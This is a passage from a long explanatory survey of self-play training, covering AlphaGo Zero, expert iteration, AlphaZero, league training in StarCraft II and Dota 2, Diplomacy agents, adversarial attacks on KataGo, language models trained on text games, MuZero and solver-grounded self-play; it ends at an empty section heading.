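The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design separately by training four designs on the same self-play games. Replacing the old type of network with a residual network, whose layers can pass their input directly to later layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

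A fairer test of self-play trained an identical network on human games instead. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained program within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. Predicting people's moves and winning are different goals, and a network that copies people also learns their mistakes. The human games came mostly from amateurs, however, so the experiment does not show how well a network would have done with the same amount of training on better players' games.

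The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero's toughest opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same training algorithm but began with human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, so it didn't need human knowledge to reach this level. Such knowledge may have made Master weaker, but the match result doesn't establish whether the human games, the features or the rollouts were responsible.

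### The gap between the network and the search

DeepMind also ran a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. It included AlphaGo Zero's network without search, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
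| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the same network. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody can check this figure directly, and ratings this far apart depend on a chain of players in between. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to anchor the scale, because ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high. A high rating also doesn't rule out blind spots, and researchers later found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs. Still, no plausible error would close a gap this large.

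The search is stronger than the network alone because it can check the network's evaluations by looking ahead. The network judges a move from the current position, while the search plays out the move and its likely replies, then evaluates the resulting positions. A capture that is hard to foresee now may be visible on the board five moves later. The search can look ahead this way because the simulator computes the exact result of each move.

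This gap gives self-play a teacher. Imitation trains a network quickly and stably, but it normally needs an expert who is better than the learner, and no such expert exists for a program that already beats every human. Adding search to the learner creates that expert. The network learns to choose in a single step what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better priors and values, and usually finds moves that the improved network still misses. Language-model training has only partial counterparts to this step.

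Through training, AlphaGo Zero's network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, almost matching AlphaGo Fan, which combined an earlier network with search on 176 graphics processors. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search overstates how much search improved on the network in each round of training, because the training games used shorter searches than the tournament did.

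### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently arrived at the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to imitate it and then guides the next expert. The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before DeepMind's paper came out.

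They tested the method on Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. They first trained the apprentice to imitate several hundred thousand choices made by plain MCTS, which has no network and judges positions by random rollouts. Without lookahead, the trained apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. They then used the apprentice to guide a new search, which beat plain MCTS in 97% of games. Plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from the apprentice's learned judgment, which applies to new positions as well as the ones it trained on.

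An experiment by Anthony and colleagues shows why AlphaGo Zero learned from **π** and not just from the move it played. They trained one network to predict the expert's chosen move and another to match the share of visits each move received. The two were about equally good at predicting the expert's choice, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the visits divide between them, so the penalty for confusing them is small and training can focus on positions where a wrong choice matters more.

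Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with the policy-gradient method that AlphaGo had used, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned faster, reached a higher level and showed no sign of instability. They attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so its plans don't depend on the habits of the current opponent.

They identify two limits on progress. The first is the gap between the old apprentice and the expert, which limits how much each round can improve play because the new apprentice can't be expected to exceed the expert it imitates. The second is how well the network can learn what the expert found, which determines how close the new apprentice gets to the expert's level. In the stone game, the gap disappears once play is perfect, because looking ahead no longer changes any move. In a larger game, it can also shrink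 because the search is too short or because the network's inaccurate values lead to worse moves in the search.

The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion at Hex, when both used 10,000 simulations. It still won 56% when MoHex had more than six times as much time. These games were on a small 9×9 board. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain a newer version of MoHex, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board. Their experiment used roughly 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero, which is evidence that the loop works without DeepMind's hardware.

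### AlphaZero: one method, three games

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied the loop to chess and shogi in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They removed the parts that suited only Go. Chess often ends in a draw, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning. Pawns move only forwards, so it could not rotate or reflect the board to get extra training positions. They also dropped the 55% test and let the newest network produce all the games. The settings were the same for all three games, apart from the amount of noise and the learning-rate schedule.

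Each game's network began with random weights and needed its own encoding of the pieces and moves.

| Game | Training time | Overtook | After | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours | Beat Stockfish: 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 2 hours | Beat Elmo in 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero in 61% of games |

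Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, both used alpha-beta search, which examines every move except those it can prove irrelevant or skips under hand-written rules. Stockfish looked at about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero looked at 60,000.

AlphaZero's ability to win while searching a thousandth of the positions also bears on why neural networks did poorly in chess in the 1990s. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, suggests an explanation. Alpha-beta search assumes that each side takes the move with the best value, so a single badly overrated position can determine which move is chosen. MCTS averages many values, and errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a player can choose among 100 positions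 that are all truly worth 0, and the network misjudges each independently by about 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.25, but the average will be off by only about 0.01. The explanation is plausible, though the paper did not test it by pairing the same network with both kinds of search.

The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the networks. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games for chess, or more than 1,300 per second for nine hours. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate those games, and about 178 years to generate the games for the 13 days of Go training. Self-play had replaced human examples with computation, which was practical only because an exact simulator could run in parallel on thousands of chips.

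The three games belong to a narrow class of two-player games with opposed interests, fixed rules and no hidden information. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues had described their approach as most directly applicable to games of this kind.

### The objections to the Stockfish match

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 with a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Many chess programmers thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. As chess24 reported, they objected that it had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed, ran on an unusual number of processor cores and had exactly one minute for each move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, explained the last complaint in a statement to Chess.com, which Pineta reposted on a forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*.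 He and his colleagues had put much work into making Stockfish recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which it couldn't do with a fixed time per move.

The final paper, in the journal *Science*, addressed most of these objections. In its 1,000-game match, shown in the table, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship it won. AlphaZero scored 57.5%, down from 64% in the first match, which reduces its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 50. The critics were therefore right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's advantage, or at least that its margin depended on the conditions, but AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every one it lost.

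Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a stored set of good first moves. They started further matches from common human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won every match, so its success probably did not depend on a few favourite openings.

AlphaZero and Stockfish still ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 processor cores, but Stockfish could not use TPUs, so no match could run both programs as designed on the same machine. DeepMind varied the thinking time instead. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, AlphaZero still beat it while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero won 46% of their games.

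## Opponents of matching strength

AlphaZero always had an opponent of equal strength because its newest network played both sides of all 44 million of its chess training games. In many other games, a program that trains only against its latest self keeps cycling through the same strategies or learns habits that fail against other opponents.

### What a close game teaches

A learner gets the most information from a result that was hard to predict. If draws are impossible, the result of an even game carries one bit of information. If one side wins 90% of the time, the average result carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08.

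A mismatch also makes improvement harder to detect. Suppose a change to the weights makes the learner 20 Elo points stronger. Against an equal opponent, its expected score rises from 50% to 52.9%. Against an opponent rated 800 points higher, its expected score rises from 0.99% to 1.11%. The learner would need more than 20 times as many games against the stronger opponent to tell this gain from luck.

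A learner that plays a copy of itself avoids such mismatches throughout training. But it always scores about 50% against that copy, whether it is improving or stuck in one of Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states. Telling these cases apart requires games against an outside opponent, such as Pubeval or Stockfish.

### Going round in circles

Beating the latest version counts as progress only if strength is transitive, meaning that whoever beats a player also beats everyone that player beats. Strength isn't transitive in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that starts with rock and keeps switching to whatever beats its latest version will play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the learner doesn't improve.

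In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which the learner plays the best reply to the average of all its past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner starts with rock and breaks ties by choosing the move it has played least, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on in runs of three.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent could win per game |
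|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 |
| 90 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 1/90 |
| 900 | 301 | 299 | 300 | 1/900 |

The last column is calculated for a game that scores a win as one point and a loss as minus one, against an opponent who knows the proportions but not the order. As the proportions in the record approach one third each, the opponent has less to exploit.

The naive learner also plays each move a third of the time, but only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock earns two points (and the loser loses two), the best mix becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The naive learner still cycles through the three moves equally, so an opponent who always plays rock wins an average of a third of a point per game. Fictitious play approaches the right proportions, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it does so in every two-player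 zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

Her proof applies to the average of the learner's past moves. The learner's next move stays predictable, so a program has to keep its old versions, or train a network to imitate all of them, to benefit from the average.

### What two-player zero-sum games guarantee

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side in such a game has an optimal mix of strategies, which guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. If the players alternate seats, that result is an even score. A program that reached this mix through self-play would therefore at least break even, on average, against anyone, including people whose style it had never met, so in principle it needs no human games.

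The guarantee applies to the optimal mix, and a network partway through training may be far from it. Even the optimal mix is only guaranteed not to lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move equally often only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

Even this no longer holds with a third player. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a point, and if all three agree, nobody pays. The game is still zero-sum. Three copies of a player that always chooses heads are in equilibrium, because any copy that switched would lose two points. But a copy playing with two people who always choose tails loses two points every round. No other strategy is safe either, because if the two opponents secretly agree to choose the same random side each round, the third player loses one point per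 round on average whatever it does.

Two-player games can cause similar trouble when the players share interests. Cars that learn to drive only among copies of themselves may all settle on the left side of the road, which works until they meet cars that keep right. Fictitious play can also fail in two-player games that are not zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed one in which it cycles for ever.

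### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 is an online battle game between two teams of five, and StarCraft II is a war game usually played one against one. Both have two opposing sides, so the guarantee applies in principle, but they are far too large for a program to compute exact best responses to all its past versions. Two systems from 2019 approximated the remedy by playing against some of their old versions.

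*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a Dota 2 team. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, because a team trained only against its latest self can forget how to handle other styles. Every ten training iterations, the current version joined the pool of past opponents. Each past version had a quality score that fell when the current version beat it, so easy opponents came up less often.

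Training lasted ten months and, by OpenAI's count, covered about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against teams from the public, and 29 teams beat it at least once. The games used only 17 of the more than 100 characters, and the designers rewarded the system for intermediate achievements as well as for winning.

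Cycles matter more in StarCraft II, where one kind of army counters another. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar trained in a league of twelve learners.

| Learners | Number | Trained against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one for each of the game's races | Current main agents in 35% of games, the league's past players in most of the rest | To beat everyone |
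| Main exploiters | 3 | Mostly the current main agents | To find the main agents' weaknesses |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players from the whole league | To find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. A main exploiter that had found a winning trick went back to its starting weights to look for another, while a frozen copy stayed in the league for the main agents to learn to beat. The league chose past opponents by difficulty, weighting each one by (1 − *x*) raised to some power, where *x* is the learner's chance of beating it. With a power of two, an opponent the learner beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

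After 44 days the league held almost 900 players. The final main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's public server. In DeepMind's smaller comparisons, plain self-play produced a high Elo rating but more forgetting, meaning that agents did worse against their own earlier versions. AlphaStar also learned from human play, first imitating 971,000 recorded games, and Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical.

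### Where the cycles are

Plain self-play did very well in chess and Go, yet StarCraft II needed a league. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) suggests an explanation. It pictures a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the weakest at the bottom, and the width at each height represents how many of them beat one another in cycles. The shape resembles a spinning top, narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play terribly or perfectly, and wide in the middle because there are a great many ways to be mediocre.

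The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, the strategies use harmless moves to identify each other early in the game, then win or lose as agreed. No sensible training run would meet such artificial players, so the proof is weak evidence of how often cycles cause trouble. To investigate that, they sampled strategies of varying strength from small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, as well as players from AlphaStar's league, and mostly found the same shape.

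In this picture, a learner improves reliably only if it can beat a set of opponents that covers the variety of play at its current level. It therefore needs a large population at middle skill levels, where play is most varied, and few opponents near the top. Starting from human games can take a learner past the most varied levels, which would help explain why AlphaStar depended on them. The picture also suggests that AlphaZero did well with a single opponent because its search kept it out of most of the cycles, though Czarnecki and colleagues did not map full-size Go.

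### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Taking territory usually requires support from other units, often a rival's, so players need allies they will eventually have to betray.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for the version of Diplomacy without messages in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, using self-play and no human games. It became superhuman in a two-player variant, as the theory gave reason to hope. In the seven-player game, they seated one self-play agent with six copies of a bot that had learned from human games, and it won less than its fair share of one seventh. The human-trained bot also did badly among six self-play agents. Each had learned the customs of its own group, like the players who always choose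 heads. The experiment used bots modelled on people rather than people themselves, but it is still fair evidence that the self-play agent would have been a poor partner for humans.

The same team corrected this by keeping self-play near human behaviour. The agent chooses each action *a* to maximise expected value minus a penalty of λ × log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), where π is its own probability for the action and τ is the probability that a network trained on human games assigns to it. The best policy under this rule sets π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(value of *a* / λ). Suppose that people choose a move worth 0.2 90% of the time and a move worth 0.4 the other 10%. The agent picks the better move 12% of the time with λ at 1, 45% of the time with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.02. Lowering λ from a large value towards zero therefore shifts the agent from imitating people to plain self-play.

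Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of their agent scored higher on average than anyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, from the same laboratory at Meta, added negotiation by combining a planner of this kind with a language model trained on messages from human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it averaged more than double the score of its human opponents.

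### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists. Exploitability measures how far a self-play program is from that strategy. It is the most the program can lose, compared with perfect play, to an opponent chosen to exploit it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains much as AlphaZero did. Nobody can compute its exploitability for full-size Go, but any opponent that beats it gives a lower bound.

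*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes how to find such an opponent. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the reply instead of its own. An earlier attack of this kind had beaten simulated humanoid fighters, but those played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

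The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, a superhuman setting. A later version of the adversary could win even against ten million visits. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group before KataGo detects the threat. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat a range of top Go programs.

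In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of the self-play games from positions containing such rings. The repaired networks resisted the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks and tried two repairs of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

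| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new ring-making adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The two networks faced different adversaries, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs made attacks harder. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the program's computation won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

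Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule against repeating positions forbids it. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. More search largely removes the problem, since the blunder is only two or three moves deep.

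Because the transformer failed too, convolutional networks can't be the sole cause, and self-play remains a likely one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning discourages exploration. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, and no training game shows the mistake. KataGo's developer gives a compatible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them. There are so many possible ring fights that each adversary probably finds one or two flaws and misses many others. This fits the results, in which defending against any one known attack was easy but the next adversary found another variant.

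Other training methods may do better. Tseng and colleagues point to training against a population of agents, as AlphaStar did, and to methods that aim directly for an equilibrium, which have beaten professionals at poker and scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. None of these methods has yet produced a Go program that withstands new attacks.

The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results can't show whether the stronger networks KataGo has since adopted, most recently a large model released in April 2026, have the same flaws. KataGo's developers warn that their ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only one another, and they vary the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

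In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning two extra stones on the board at the start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought people might need six. KataGo started the deciding game an estimated 18.5 points behind and lost by 11.5. Shin built up territory and avoided complicated fights, so this looks like ordinary strong play rather than the kind of trick the adversaries use. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

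KataGo is therefore superhuman in the sense that it beats every person who plays normally on even terms. The handicap match suggests that its lead is smaller than some experts believed, and the adversaries show that it can still lose to a bad player with the right plan. Ratings from self-play or games against sensible opponents don't measure this worst case.

### Language models playing text games

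Language models can also play copies of themselves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with three cards and one round of betting) and a simple negotiation game. The aim was to find out whether the skills would carry over to mathematics and other reasoning tests.

One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and it learned from the results by a policy-gradient method like AlphaGo's. In games like tic-tac-toe, the first player wins more often, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the seat's average result in that game from each result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, worth +1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning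 shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

Comparing self-play with training against fixed opponents helps show the value of a matched opponent. A model trained against random moves collapsed. Models trained against the language models Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off. The win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model's win rate against its own recent version stayed between 50% and 53%. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model had learned to exploit Gemini, but it could equally reflect ordinary learning. The smaller gains on the reasoning tests by models trained against fixed opponents are better evidence.

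Those tests were eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
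| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains are large for a method that used no mathematics problems, but they are concentrated in the base models in the first three rows, which had little or no training in answering questions. The last two models already had such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. For the Llama model, imitation beat self-play on two of the mathematics tests.

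Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about a point. Before training, the model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash than a random player did. After training on all three games, it won 59.5% of its games against Gemini, averaged over six kinds of game, compared with 57.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The most likely explanation is that self-play mostly taught the base models to reason step by step and give a usable answer, which they could partly do already, and added less new ability.

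Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that specific reasoning habits carried over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, working through cases one at a time appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results do not show that the games caused the gains in mathematics.

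*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models by self-play on both cooperative and competitive games. Placing the trained model in existing systems of several cooperating models produced an average gain of 3.5% across all benchmarks. The largest gain was 10.0%, on AIME, a mathematics competition.

A matched opponent also stops helping once an agent has mastered a small game. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and once both copies have learned it, neither can learn more from playing the other. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by SPIRAL's first author and his collaborators, argues more broadly that an agent stops improving once it has exhausted a fixed set of training environments.

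## Simulators and their substitutes

A computer can run tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II exactly according to their rules, but most human work has no such simulator. Developers of language models have found substitutes, which become less exact as the tasks get closer to ordinary work.

### What the game programs were given

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero and say that this knowledge would have to be replaced before the program could learn a different game.

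| Built-in knowledge | What the program used it for |
|---|---|
| The exact position that follows from any move | Looking ahead in the search |
| The legal moves in every position | Leaving illegal moves out |
| When a game ends: after two passes, or after 722 moves | Making sure that even random games finish |
| A scoring rule that works for any final position | Deciding who won, in training games and in the search |
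| The 19×19 grid | The layout of the network's input |
| The symmetries of the board and of the two colours | Extra training positions, and one point of view for both players |

Human rules for scoring Go assume that the players have settled the borders of their territory, but beginners who move at random stop long before that. For training and search, Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any position. They kept the Chinese rules for matches.

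Like any board game on a computer, Go also allowed unlimited play and an instant return to any position.

The simulator ran the training games, 4.9 million of them in the three-day run, and computed the positions that the search examined. With 1,600 simulations per move and about 150 moves per game, the search went through roughly a trillion positions, compared with fewer than a billion in the games. Lookahead is also harder than play to reproduce outside a computer. A table-tennis robot can play a rally against a person, but it can't put the ball back at the same point in the air 1,600 times to compare strokes.

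### MuZero: lookahead without the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, learned its own model for the lookahead. Its network has three parts. The first converts the current board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third converts a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions. The search works much as it did in AlphaZero, but it steps from one hidden state to the next without using the rules.

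To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds in the next five moves the players made. After each move, it compares its predictions with the move probabilities from the search at that point, the game's final result and any rewards along the way. The hidden state only has to lead to good predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

MuZero's search therefore did without the true next position, the list of legal moves, and the rules for when a game is over and who has won. MuZero still needed the real game to practise in. After every move it actually played, the game program returned the true position and the legal moves, and at the end of the game it returned the result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

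Real games also corrected the learned model's errors. If the model overrates a move, the search tends to choose it, and the next round of training then updates the model with the actual result. This takes a lot of real play. MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, and the main version used 20 billion frames for each, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused old games needed 200 million frames for each, or about 39 days.

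### Where practice is not free

Tesauro's 1995 warning about fields without a simulator covered robot control as well as finance. A backgammon program acts by choosing among the positions it could reach next. A robot acts by sending commands to motors, so it has to learn a forward model, which predicts the movement each command produces. A trading program may have only a fixed record of past prices to learn from, and that record doesn't include how other traders would have reacted to its orders.

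MuZero addresses only part of this warning. It learned a forward model good enough for strong play, but it did so from practically unlimited experience, which the robot and the trader lack. Tesauro advised starting with problems that a computer can simulate almost completely, such as planning a robot's path, where the difficulty is choosing the route rather than driving the motors. Language-model developers have mostly followed the same strategy by starting with code and mathematics.

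### Interpreters, proof assistants and solvers

The most exact substitutes are programs that people had already built for other purposes. A program interpreter takes code and an input and returns the output or an error message, usually within seconds. Running the code is the real event, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language and reports either that the proof is complete or where it fails. It can also show what remains to be proved after each step, so a search can explore different continuations much as AlphaZero explored moves.

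An interpreter will run a program that solves the wrong problem, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a badly translated theorem, because neither can check whether the task itself is the right one. A recent attempt at full self-play with a mathematical solver has the same limitation.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a language model to turn planning problems in plain English into equations and code. The problems are linear, meaning that their goals and limits are weighted sums, though some quantities may have to be whole numbers. In their system, OPT-Zero, one model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a story, the equations behind it and code to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the best answer to such problems, then solves the equations to produce a reference answer. As solver,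 the model sees only the story and must write its own equations and code, which are scored against the reference during training.

Gurobi can't check whether a formulation matches the story it came from. In one of the first stories that the proposer wrote, a company makes product A at a profit of $5 a unit and product B at $4. Each unit of A takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour, and each unit of B takes 3 units and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours. If it can make fractions of a unit, the best plan is 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for $177.50. If it can't, the best plan is 8 of A and 34 of B, for $176. Gurobi solves either version correctly, but choosing between them requires the story, which it doesn't have. Here the mistake would go unnoticed, since training accepts any answer within 1% of the reference and these two differ by 0.85%.

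A filter catches many larger mismatches between a problem's story and its equations. The solver tries each new problem eight times, and the system discards the problem if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. If the story doesn't match the equations, all eight will usually fail. But if the model misreads its own story in the same way when writing the problem and when solving it, the faulty problem can stay in the training set.

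Jiang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion weights, and ran 15 rounds. They tested the resulting model on 1,492 problems from six existing collections, counting an answer as correct if it came within 5% of the known best value.

| System | Annotated training problems | Score on all 1,492 problems | Score on the 111 problems of MAMO-ComplexLP |
|---|---|---|---|
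| Qwen3-8B, the standard release | none of this kind | 71.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion weights | none of this kind | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| SIRL | 10,000 | 87.1% | 45.9% |
| StepORLM | 50,000 | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| OPT-Zero | 0 | 90.3% | 58.6% |

OPT-Zero matched the best specialised model overall without any annotated problems, but StepORLM solved 21 more of the 111 complex problems in the last column. Jiang and colleagues also claim the best result among specialised models on IndustryOR, a set of only 42 industrial problems. OPT-Zero solved one more of these than StepORLM, and OpenAI's general model o4-mini solved six more than OPT-Zero.

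The training took about 73 hours on four H100 graphics processors, or 292 processor-hours. Jiang and colleagues put the figure for SIRL at 384. With 64 problems a round and eight attempts at each, the solver made fewer than 8,000 training attempts, a tiny number by the standards of games, but the base model could already read the stories and write code.

Graded rewards also helped. A failed attempt could still earn partial credit for a valid set of equations or for code that ran. When Jiang and colleagues gave the solver credit only for fully correct attempts, the overall score fell from 90.3% to 79.9%.

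### Software sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer system where a model can act without harming anything outside it. The model sends commands, and the sandbox returns whatever the software prints and keeps the changed files. Developers can reset it by restoring a saved copy. OPT-Zero's sandbox is very simple. It runs each piece of generated code as a separate process and stops it after 60 seconds, so that an endless loop can't halt training. More elaborate sandboxes contain a whole code repository, a web shop or an office suite.

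A sandbox runs real software, which behaves as it does elsewhere. The sandbox only approximates everything around that software in real work, such as customers who change their minds or other people editing the same files. Builders usually check a programming sandbox by running its tests before and after a known repair, to confirm that they fail and then pass. This shows that the task is solvable, but not that the repair is the only way to pass.

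Each sandbox takes skilled work to build. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, and that start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to supply them.

### Environments written by a model

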